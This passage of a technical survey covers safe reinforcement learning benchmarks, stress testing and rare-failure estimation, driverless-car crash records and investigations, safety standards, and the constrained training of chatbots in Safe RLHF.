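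Two recent studies show how much the choice of limit matters. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the usual limit of 25. Kanwar and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so they set the limit to zero and used the most difficult level of each navigation task. Both teams trained each algorithm five times. These are some of their results for Point Goal, in which the simplest robot has to reach a series of places:

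| Algorithm | Reward and cost, limit 25 (Belouadah and colleagues) | Reward and cost, limit 0 (Kanwar and colleagues) | Runs with no violation, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 and 22.0 | 2.8 and 42 | 47% |
| CPO | 22.6 and 26.9 | −1.5 and 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | 19.3 and 24.8 | −2.5 and 8.7 | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 15.6 and 30.8 | 6.5 and 88 | 34% |
| CSPO | 23.8 and 23.7 | not tested | not tested |
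| SB-TRPO | not tested | 2.4 and 18 | 68% |

CPO slightly exceeded the limit of 25, as it had in 2019, but with a limit of zero it was one of the safest algorithms, because the robot more or less abandoned the task. CPO's total reward was negative, and since the reward is mostly for moving towards the goal, this means that the robot tended to move away. C-TRPO, whose trust region contains only feasible policies, behaved the same way.

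SB-TRPO, Kanwar and colleagues' own method, kept the reward positive, and 68 per cent of its runs had no violation. Its average cost of 18 unsafe steps per run would have met the usual limit of 25, but the runs with violations must have averaged about 56 unsafe steps each. Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend adding safeguards when a system goes into use.

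CSPO is Belouadah and colleagues' own method, so both teams were testing an algorithm they had an interest in. CSPO did best within the limit on all four navigation tasks, but not on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. There, FOCOPS, an earlier method that also restricts the size of each update, got a reward of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, while CSPO got 2,008 at a cost of 15.5.

The most useful comparison so far comes from a team that was not proposing a new algorithm. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Their simulator runs on graphics processors, which let them train each method ten times on each version, for 500 million steps per run. Ray and colleagues had used 10 million steps for Point and Car. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the evaluation, which took two weeks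 on one processor, would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on 23 of the 24 versions, more than any other method, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods on only two. P3O, which increases a penalty when the policy exceeds the limit, had the highest safe reward on eight versions and stayed within the limit on 17. FOCOPS had the highest on six and stayed within the limit on 20. Subtracting the cost from the reward, without setting any limit, kept the average cost below 25 on 12. The best choice of algorithm therefore depends on whether the designer gives priority to safety or performance.

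Other recent results for Lagrangian methods are worse. In the experiments in *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, they stayed above the cost limit for long periods. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car in a different benchmark, Bullet Safety-Gym, after one or two million training steps. The car exceeded the limit in 20.8 per cent of runs. In nearly two-thirds of those, or 13.2 per cent of all runs, it exceeded four times the limit. Longer training may explain part of the difference, because it gives the multiplier more time to settle, but the tasks and settings also differ.

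Tomilin and colleagues also give reasons to distrust small differences between algorithms. The 95 per cent confidence interval around a final score extended about 40 per cent either side of the average with three training runs, and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks the first three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it did after 20 runs. Settings unrelated to safety can also change the ranking. On a task in which the Point robot pushes a block, lowering one such setting of PPO from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three safe methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. A researcher who tunes a new algorithm more carefully than the old ones could easily produce an improvement of this size.

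### What the benchmarks leave out

In all these experiments, the designers decide what counts as harm, and the program reports it to the learner without error as a cost signal. The easier Goal tasks in Safety Gym contain a vase that the robot can hit without incurring any cost, so a robot that hit it on every run could have a perfect safety score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the same problem, also using a vase. An algorithm that relies only on the cost signal to avoid harm cannot solve it.

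The robots also behave unsafely many times while they learn. One aim given in *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the benchmark, is a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents without having any. But a Point robot whose unsafe behavior stayed exactly at the limit throughout its 10 million training steps would behave unsafely on 250,000 of them. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that keep no memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

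Final scores do not show violations that occurred earlier in training. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a simulated humanoid has to run below a speed limit. They examined the training of four safe methods on this task. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. Belouadah and colleagues measure how often each method exceeds the limit during training, but only after the first 30 per cent. Kanwar and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting where violations do no harm, and they leave safe exploration out of their study.

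Shields can prevent violations during training, as they did in the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues. But those learners started with a model of their surroundings, while the algorithms in the tables above had to discover hazards by encountering them. Kanwar and colleagues treat shields as complementary to their method, which seems right, since a shield could prevent many of the violations that remain after training.

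### The cost of random testing

Once a system is finished, engineers want to know how it might fail and how often. The simplest method is to run the simulator many times with random weather, sensor errors and traffic, and count the failures.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each run. After N independent runs, the expected number of failures is Np, and when failures are rare the count typically varies by about the square root of Np. The relative error of the estimated probability is therefore

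relative error ≈ √(Np) / Np = 1 / √(Np)

For an error of 10 per cent, Np must be 100, so engineers need to see about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than three years, and the engineers would have to start again after every significant change to the software.

Showing only that failures are rare takes fewer runs. If three million runs produce no failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure per run is below one in a million, but they have no example of a failure to learn from.

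### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to search for failures directly. The system under test stays fixed while a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses disturbances such as the wind, the sensor noise and the behaviour of other vehicles. The second program is rewarded for making the system fail in a way that is likely to occur.

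Likelihood matters because a search can almost always find some failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Engineers would learn little about how to improve their car from a report full of such crashes.

The program can favour likely sequences of disturbances by adding the logarithm of each disturbance's probability to the reward. Disturbances at different steps are independent, so the probability of a sequence is the product of their probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A run that ends without a failure receives a penalty, which is smaller if the system came close to failing, so the search can make progress before it finds a failure.

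Suppose that a car hits a queue of traffic if its distance sensor makes either one huge error, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or three small errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The huge error contributes −9.2 to the score. The three small errors contribute −2.3 each, or −6.9 in total, so the program ranks the small errors higher. Together they have a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times that of the huge error, so engineers should deal with them first.

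Lee and colleagues choose disturbances using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences it has tried, spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well, and occasionally returns to neglected ones. Simulators produce their random events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seeds always give the same events. Their search only has to choose a seed at each step, so it is practical for large simulators whose internal workings are hidden or too complicated to analyse. It can also replay any promising sequence exactly by reusing the same seeds.

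Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system described earlier, while the Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They used the method to find the most likely near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft, and reported their results to the developers. The simulations complement the proofs about the prototype neural networks because a simulator can include the actual software, unreliable sensors and several aircraft at once.

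They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by running both systems in parallel simulators and rewarding the search for finding encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. Such encounters can exist even if ACAS X is much safer overall, and random testing is particularly bad at finding them because they require one system to fail and the other not to. The same method could show whether a software update has introduced a new fault.

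Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's route. They looked for inconsistencies in the predicted horizontal path, which become apparent only at the end of a run, so they adapted the search to score whole runs. The adapted search found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

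Researchers have also applied the method to driving. Lee and colleagues cite work by Koren and others, who replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning to analyse the safety of autonomous cars. The main change is that the disturbances now include the movements of pedestrians and other drivers, which are much harder to assign probabilities to than sensor noise.

A search of this kind cannot give the overall probability of failure. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in ten million, there may be a thousand others, each ten times less likely. Together, those would cause a failure once in 100,000 runs, a hundred times as often as the sequence the search reported.

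### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Importance sampling can estimate the overall probability with far fewer runs. Engineers make the dangerous events more common in the simulator, then correct for this by giving each failure a smaller weight. If p(x) is the normal probability of a sequence of events x, and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from N runs is

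estimated probability = (1/N) Σ fail(x) · p(x) / q(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the system failed on that run and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a car crashes only when its camera fails, the road is icy and the car in front brakes suddenly. If each of these has an independent probability of 1 in 100, the probability of a crash is one in a million. In simulation, engineers could raise each probability to 1 in 2, so that one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash is then weighted by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 millionths, so the average over all runs is the correct probability of one in a million. The error falls to 10 per cent after about 700 runs. Random testing would need about 100 million runs to reach the same error.

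The saving depends on knowing which events to make more common. Suppose the car also crashes when the sun is at a particular angle, which has a probability of 9 in a million, and nobody thought of this. The true probability of a crash is about 10 in a million, but 700 runs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including the dangerous sun angle. The engineers would almost certainly report a figure ten times too low, and their calculated error would still be about 10 per cent.

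Some methods search for the important events automatically. The cross-entropy method, for example, repeatedly adjusts the simulator's probabilities to make events like those in the runs that came closest to failing more likely. This helps only if some of the early runs come close to each kind of failure. Lee and colleagues add that such methods, unlike their tree search, do not use the fact that events happen in sequence.

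Corso and colleagues distinguish estimating the probability of failure from searching for failures. Besides reinforcement learning and importance sampling, their review covers general optimisation and path-planning methods, which grow a tree of possible situations until one branch reaches a failure. For very large systems, they also describe ways to split the problem into smaller parts. Using several of these methods on one system makes sense because a search may reveal a kind of failure that engineers can then include in their importance sampling.

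### The gap between simulator and world

The main objection to this evidence is that a simulator differs from the real world in ways that may matter for safety. For example, if the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, a car that always stops in time in simulation can hit stopped traffic on the road.

Learning can make such errors more dangerous, because a policy trained to maximise reward within a cost limit tends to end up close to that limit. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO's average costs were between 23.4 and 24.4, just below the limit of 25. If real costs were 7 per cent higher than simulated ones, CSPO would exceed the limit on all four. Designers could leave a margin by training with a lower limit, but they would need to know roughly how wrong the simulator is.

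Sensors are another weak point. By default, Safety Gym calculates a robot's distance readings from the positions of the objects, with a separate set of readings for each kind of object, so the robot never has to work out whether something is a vase or a pillar. Tomilin and colleagues tested robots that had to learn from camera images instead. On three navigation tasks, every method they tried earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the cost limit. On the other five tasks, no method, including ordinary PPO, learned anything useful from images. These images came from a simulator, so the results probably understate the difficulty of using a real camera.

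People are even harder to simulate. Ray and colleagues expected this difficulty to eventually lead developers to train some systems in the real world, which is why they thought safe exploration was so important.

One way to reduce the gap is to vary the simulator during training so that a policy cannot depend on its exact details. If a simulated car's brakes normally slow it by 5 metres per second squared, engineers could vary the figure between 4 and 6, and the car would learn to leave more room. This works for errors that the designers thought to include, as with the robust margins discussed earlier. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark that can disturb a robot's commands, sensor readings and mass properties in a repeatable way, and used it to compare traditional controllers with learned ones.

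Researchers can also test the finished policy on a real machine. Tomilin and colleagues cite work in which robots trained in fast simulators went on to perform their tasks in the real world, so differences between simulation and reality do not always make a policy fail. That work relied on carefully designed rewards rather than explicit safety limits. All the measured comparisons of safe learning algorithms described above took place in simulation, so they do not show whether the ranking would be the same on real robots. The rankings already change between simulated tasks, as CPO's record shows, so it would be surprising if they carried over unchanged.

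The gap between simulation and reality matters less when engineers are looking for failures. If a search finds a simulated crash, they can examine the sequence of events to check whether it could happen on the real system. A false alarm wastes some of their time. Failures that the simulator cannot produce, such as those caused by a type of sensor fault that nobody modelled, are a more serious problem.

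Errors in the assumed probabilities matter most for estimates of very small probabilities, because they multiply. In the example with the camera, the ice and the sudden braking, if each event is really twice as likely as the engineers assumed, a crash is eight times as likely as they estimated, however many simulations they run. They can check each of the three probabilities against real data, since events that happen once in 100 trips are common enough to measure. They also have to check that the events are independent, because drivers may well brake suddenly more often on ice. To confirm the figure of one in a million directly, they would need about three million real trips without a crash.

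## Operating records: driverless cars and aircraft

Driverless taxis have now travelled far enough on public roads for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The rarer the harm, the more driving this comparison needs. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so a company that wants 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is below r must drive about 3/r miles without a death.

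Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research institute. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries were much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

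Demonstrating a modest improvement takes far longer. RAND calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 5 billion miles to show that they cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the safer cars about 43.6. The second number varies by chance by about 6.6 (its square root), so the difference of 10.9 is only just large enough for 95 per cent confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters for a fleet with two or three deaths, but with more than 40, an exact method would still give an answer in the billions of miles.

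All these calculations assume that the cars stay the same, but companies keep updating their software. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US, pools the crashes of all its software versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each one. A fault in a recent update could therefore go unnoticed among years of good driving by earlier versions.

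### Driverless and human crash rates

The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has required from operators of driverless cars since 2021. These include scrapes that no human driver would report to the police, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the 736 crashes, 159 qualified.

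NHTSA does not require operators to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's researchers wrote the largest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles. On its website, the company applies the same methods to newer data, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo bases the human crash rate on police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

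| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash a person would report to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

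The intervals in the last column are calculated by treating the approximate number of Waymo crashes behind each rate (64, 183, 80 and 3) as a Poisson count and the human rate as exact. They allow for chance but not for mistakes in the data. The results also vary between cities. IIHS found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had little data, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

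Far less is known about deaths. The last row of the table includes fatal crashes, but Waymo does not report them separately because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the US rate in 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 3.3 deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance, and a fleet would have about a 16 per cent chance of at most one. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads.

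Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, which makes small numbers of deaths even harder to interpret. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method would count a death like this even if the driverless car did nothing wrong.

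### Objections to the comparison

Critics can object that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with all drivers shows how the cars change the safety of existing roads. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but it doesn't show whether the taxis drive as well as a careful person in a modern car.

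*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Compared with all drivers, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. Compared only with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

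Other professional drivers would also make a useful benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless taxis in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers. At the time, Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles there, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Cruise had the higher crash rate, so Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' cars are.

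A second dispute concerns where and when the cars drive. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cite a study of how one driverless service expanded in San Francisco. In its early testing areas, human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, it used a mix of streets where the human crash rate was more than 30 per cent above that average. Comparing the service with the whole county would have made it look too safe at first and not safe enough later. Waymo's weighting by area deals with this, but it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The cities in its comparison also have very little snow.

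Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human crash rate to include them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison, which has no such adjustment, shows about the same reduction as the adjusted injury comparison, so the adjustment is unlikely to account for much of the reduction.

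Driverless taxis also often travel with nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 of the more severe driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 44 per cent of those with passengers in the driverless car, but only 14 per cent of those without. The figure for human-driven vehicles was 66 per cent. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anybody involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reply is mostly convincing. Jang's figures suggest that if passengers had been present in every crash, Waymo's injury rate would be a little over one and a half times as high, but still about 70 per cent below the human rate.

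Remote assistance makes Waymo's crash rates harder to use as evidence about its software. When a car meets a confusing situation, it can ask a human agent for information, and Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. The crash rates therefore measure the performance of the whole service, including its staff, which is what matters to passengers.

Finally, Waymo wrote the largest studies and supplied the mileage for the others. Scanlon and colleagues themselves call for peer review, access for independent researchers and benchmarks published in advance. IIHS's result makes it hard to dismiss the company's findings as a product of favourable analysis, although IIHS also had to rely on crash descriptions that operators wrote. Jang's work suggests that relying on these descriptions can matter a lot. He had a language model judge from them which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the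 recorded contact points showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

Jang's main analysis partly avoids both problems, because it needs no mileage and uses the contact points to determine who struck whom. For the more severe rear-end crashes, he divided the number of times driverless cars hit the vehicle in front by the number of times they were hit from behind. The ratio was 0.121 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that such methods suit driverless cars, because they rely on the number of times a car is hit from behind depending only on how much it drives. A car that brakes abruptly would be hit more often, which would make its ratio look better. IIHS's figures, which do use mileage, count against this explanation. Waymo's cars ran into other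 vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's.

### The Tempe crash

Crash rates show how often a system fails, but finding the cause takes an investigation. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

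The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and had about 110 metres to stop. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

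The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops caused by false alarms and expected the human operator to intervene. The operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to a poor safety culture. The crash began with a perception error, but the most serious faults were in the specification and the organisation. Proving that the software met its specification would not have prevented the woman's death, because the specification did not account for people crossing where she did.

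### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most of Uber's components did what their designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a general theory of such accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that may fail and calculates the probability that enough of them fail together. Leveson argues that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that all work as specified, so engineers should treat safety as a control problem and ask which commands keep the system safe, who or what gives them, and what that controller needs to know.

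Her method covers four ways a command can be unsafe. A car may fail to brake, brake when braking is harmful (with a lorry close behind, for instance), brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. For each, the engineer works out the possible causes, including mistaken beliefs, bad procedures and pressure from managers. The delay in Uber's software is an example of braking too late.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but in the terms used for safety filters, the taxi switched to a backup policy that was dangerous in that state. Cruise later recalled the software.

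Philip Koopman, a longtime driverless-car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that a low average crash rate is not enough. A fleet could injure fewer people overall but put pedestrians in more danger, or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human. Waymo's record with pedestrians is reassuring. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected under the human benchmark. Negligent driving around school buses remains a concern.

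Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 after its taxis drove past school buses stopped with red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the company had updated its whole fleet by November, but that NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it. The causes of these later incidents are not yet established. Passing a stopped school bus seldom ends in a collision, so a fleet could do it many times without a visible change in its crash rate.

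NHTSA is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The document that opened the investigation, NHTSA (2026), covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and gives no finding about the cause. Investigators can learn little about the rate of such crashes from one injury, but they can still learn whether the car was travelling too fast for a street where children were likely to be.

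### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Aviation has a longer record with automatic safety systems, including one of the clearest accidents of the kind Leveson describes. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board, although both carried a working TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see this advice, had told the first crew to descend, and they followed his instruction.

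The German investigators found that international rules on what to do when TCAS and a controller disagree were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also faulted the air traffic control company for tolerating the practice of leaving one controller to work alone at night. Regulators later made clear that pilots must follow TCAS. A proof that TCAS gives compatible advice to both aircraft would have been correct that night, but it would not have covered a crew that followed the controller instead.

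The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, does not rely on the pilot to respond. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to reach the point at which a recovery would come too late, Auto GCAS rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control to the pilot. This is almost exactly the form of run-time assurance described earlier, with the pilot as the unverified controller.

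The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, it saved a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn and was diving towards the ground. It is difficult to see how he could have survived without it, and a count of cases like his is strong evidence that the system saves lives. The count does not give a failure rate, though, and some of the other pilots might have recovered by themselves.

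Auto GCAS is effective partly because its task is narrow. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and the same recovery manoeuvre works in most situations. The designers of Auto GCAS also put avoiding harm and interference ahead of preventing crashes, because they reasoned that pilots would switch off a system that kept taking control unnecessarily. A driverless taxi has to predict what other people will do, and it has no single manoeuvre that is safe everywhere, as the Cruise accident showed.

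### Road-vehicle standards and the safety case

Three standards cover most of this subject for cars. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. For example, a fault that disables the brakes on a motorway would receive a high rating.

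ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. A camera may work perfectly and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Much of what went wrong in Tempe also falls into this category. Under the standard, engineers should identify such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk from those they know about, and search for those they don't.

UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, applies to products that operate without human supervision. It requires companies to argue in a safety case that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address, including maintenance, the behaviour of other road users and the software tools used in development. It does not prescribe a technology or a minimum number of test miles. A company can therefore follow it and still wrongly conclude that its product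 is acceptably safe, but others can check its reasoning for mistakes.

A company has to make its first safety case before it has an operating record, which can later support or contradict that case. Waymo says that it checks every new software version against set criteria before release, then uses crash rates to test whether that process works. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car fails to stop for a school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the first 1,000 encounters include five failures, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, since it implies only a 1 in 10 chance of even one failure. The company would then have to revise its safety case and probably its software, even if nobody had been hurt. UL 4600 requires companies to monitor such measures, which can reveal a problem long before there are enough crashes to show it.

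A good safety record in some conditions does not by itself show that a system is safe in others. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. California has since banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo has suspended freeway service everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report from Mondo, says the state imposed the ban because it considered the cars an immediate danger to public safety. Some had driven into roadworks near San Francisco and tried to get round a police roadblock. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not shown whether the cars could handle these situations.

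### Where the safety comes from

Some researchers think that formal methods could contribute much more to the safety of driverless cars. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay published online, proposes building on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of precise driving rules that researchers at Mobileye published in 2017. One rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

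Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to react, may accelerate at a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 40 metres. The car behind will then stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

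The essay suggests letting a neural network drive behind a verified safety filter that enforces these rules. The car would then never cause a crash, provided that its sensors were correct and its assumptions about brakes held, though it could still be involved in crashes that others caused. The sensor condition is hard to meet. If the car measures a gap of 45 metres when the true gap is 35, it will break the rule while its software calculates that it is obeying it. The essay proposes to handle this with measured failure rates and backup sensors, as in ordinary reliability engineering. In Tempe, however, the sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software misinterpreted what they detected.

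Developers still cannot formally verify a whole car. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) explains that formal verification requires too much computation for systems this complex, so developers rely on simulation and, late in the process, on road tests. Verification tools have improved since then, as the verification contests show, but the networks in those contests perform much simpler tasks than city driving.

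Other protections are less mathematical. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. Waymo also chooses where it operates, keeps its cars within the speed limit, and employs the remote agents. The freeway suspension shows how important such limits are, because Waymo kept its cars off freeways when it had not yet solved a problem there.

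Nobody can tell from the crash rates how much each of these measures contributes, because the taxis drove with all of them in place. The safety filter's contribution is easier to see in Auto GCAS, where it acts alone and the Air Force can examine each intervention. A taxi company could estimate one component's effect by replaying recorded trips in simulation with that component switched off, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the simulator modeled other road users' reactions.

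## Experiments that apply these methods to language models

Engineers developed these methods for machines whose motion they can describe with equations. Researchers now also apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some researchers limit a model's expected harm during training. Others check a trained model's actions as it runs, without changing the model. These checks matter most for agents, which are language models that can use software tools to do things such as issue refunds.

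### Training a chatbot under a limit on harm

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a separate network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that this network scores highly. The score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but less safe than a refusal.

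In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated these judgements. Their annotators ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled a response harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 67 per cent about safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The team then trained a reward model R to score helpfulness and a cost model C to score harm. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below it.

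Ideally, every response the chatbot could write would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

A larger d demands a lower average cost. They trained the chatbot with the Lagrangian method and its moving multiplier.

This limit is weaker than a limit on expected collisions, which also restricts how often collisions happen. Here, harmless responses have negative costs, which can cancel out the positive costs of harmful ones. If 95 responses in 100 have a cost of −1 and the other five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45. With d at zero, the chatbot meets the limit even though one response in 20 is seriously harmful.

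The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small model by current standards, and it worked well. They trained the model in three rounds, and before the second and third they searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses. On a test set with many prompts meant to provoke harm, annotators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual scale, that means it would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

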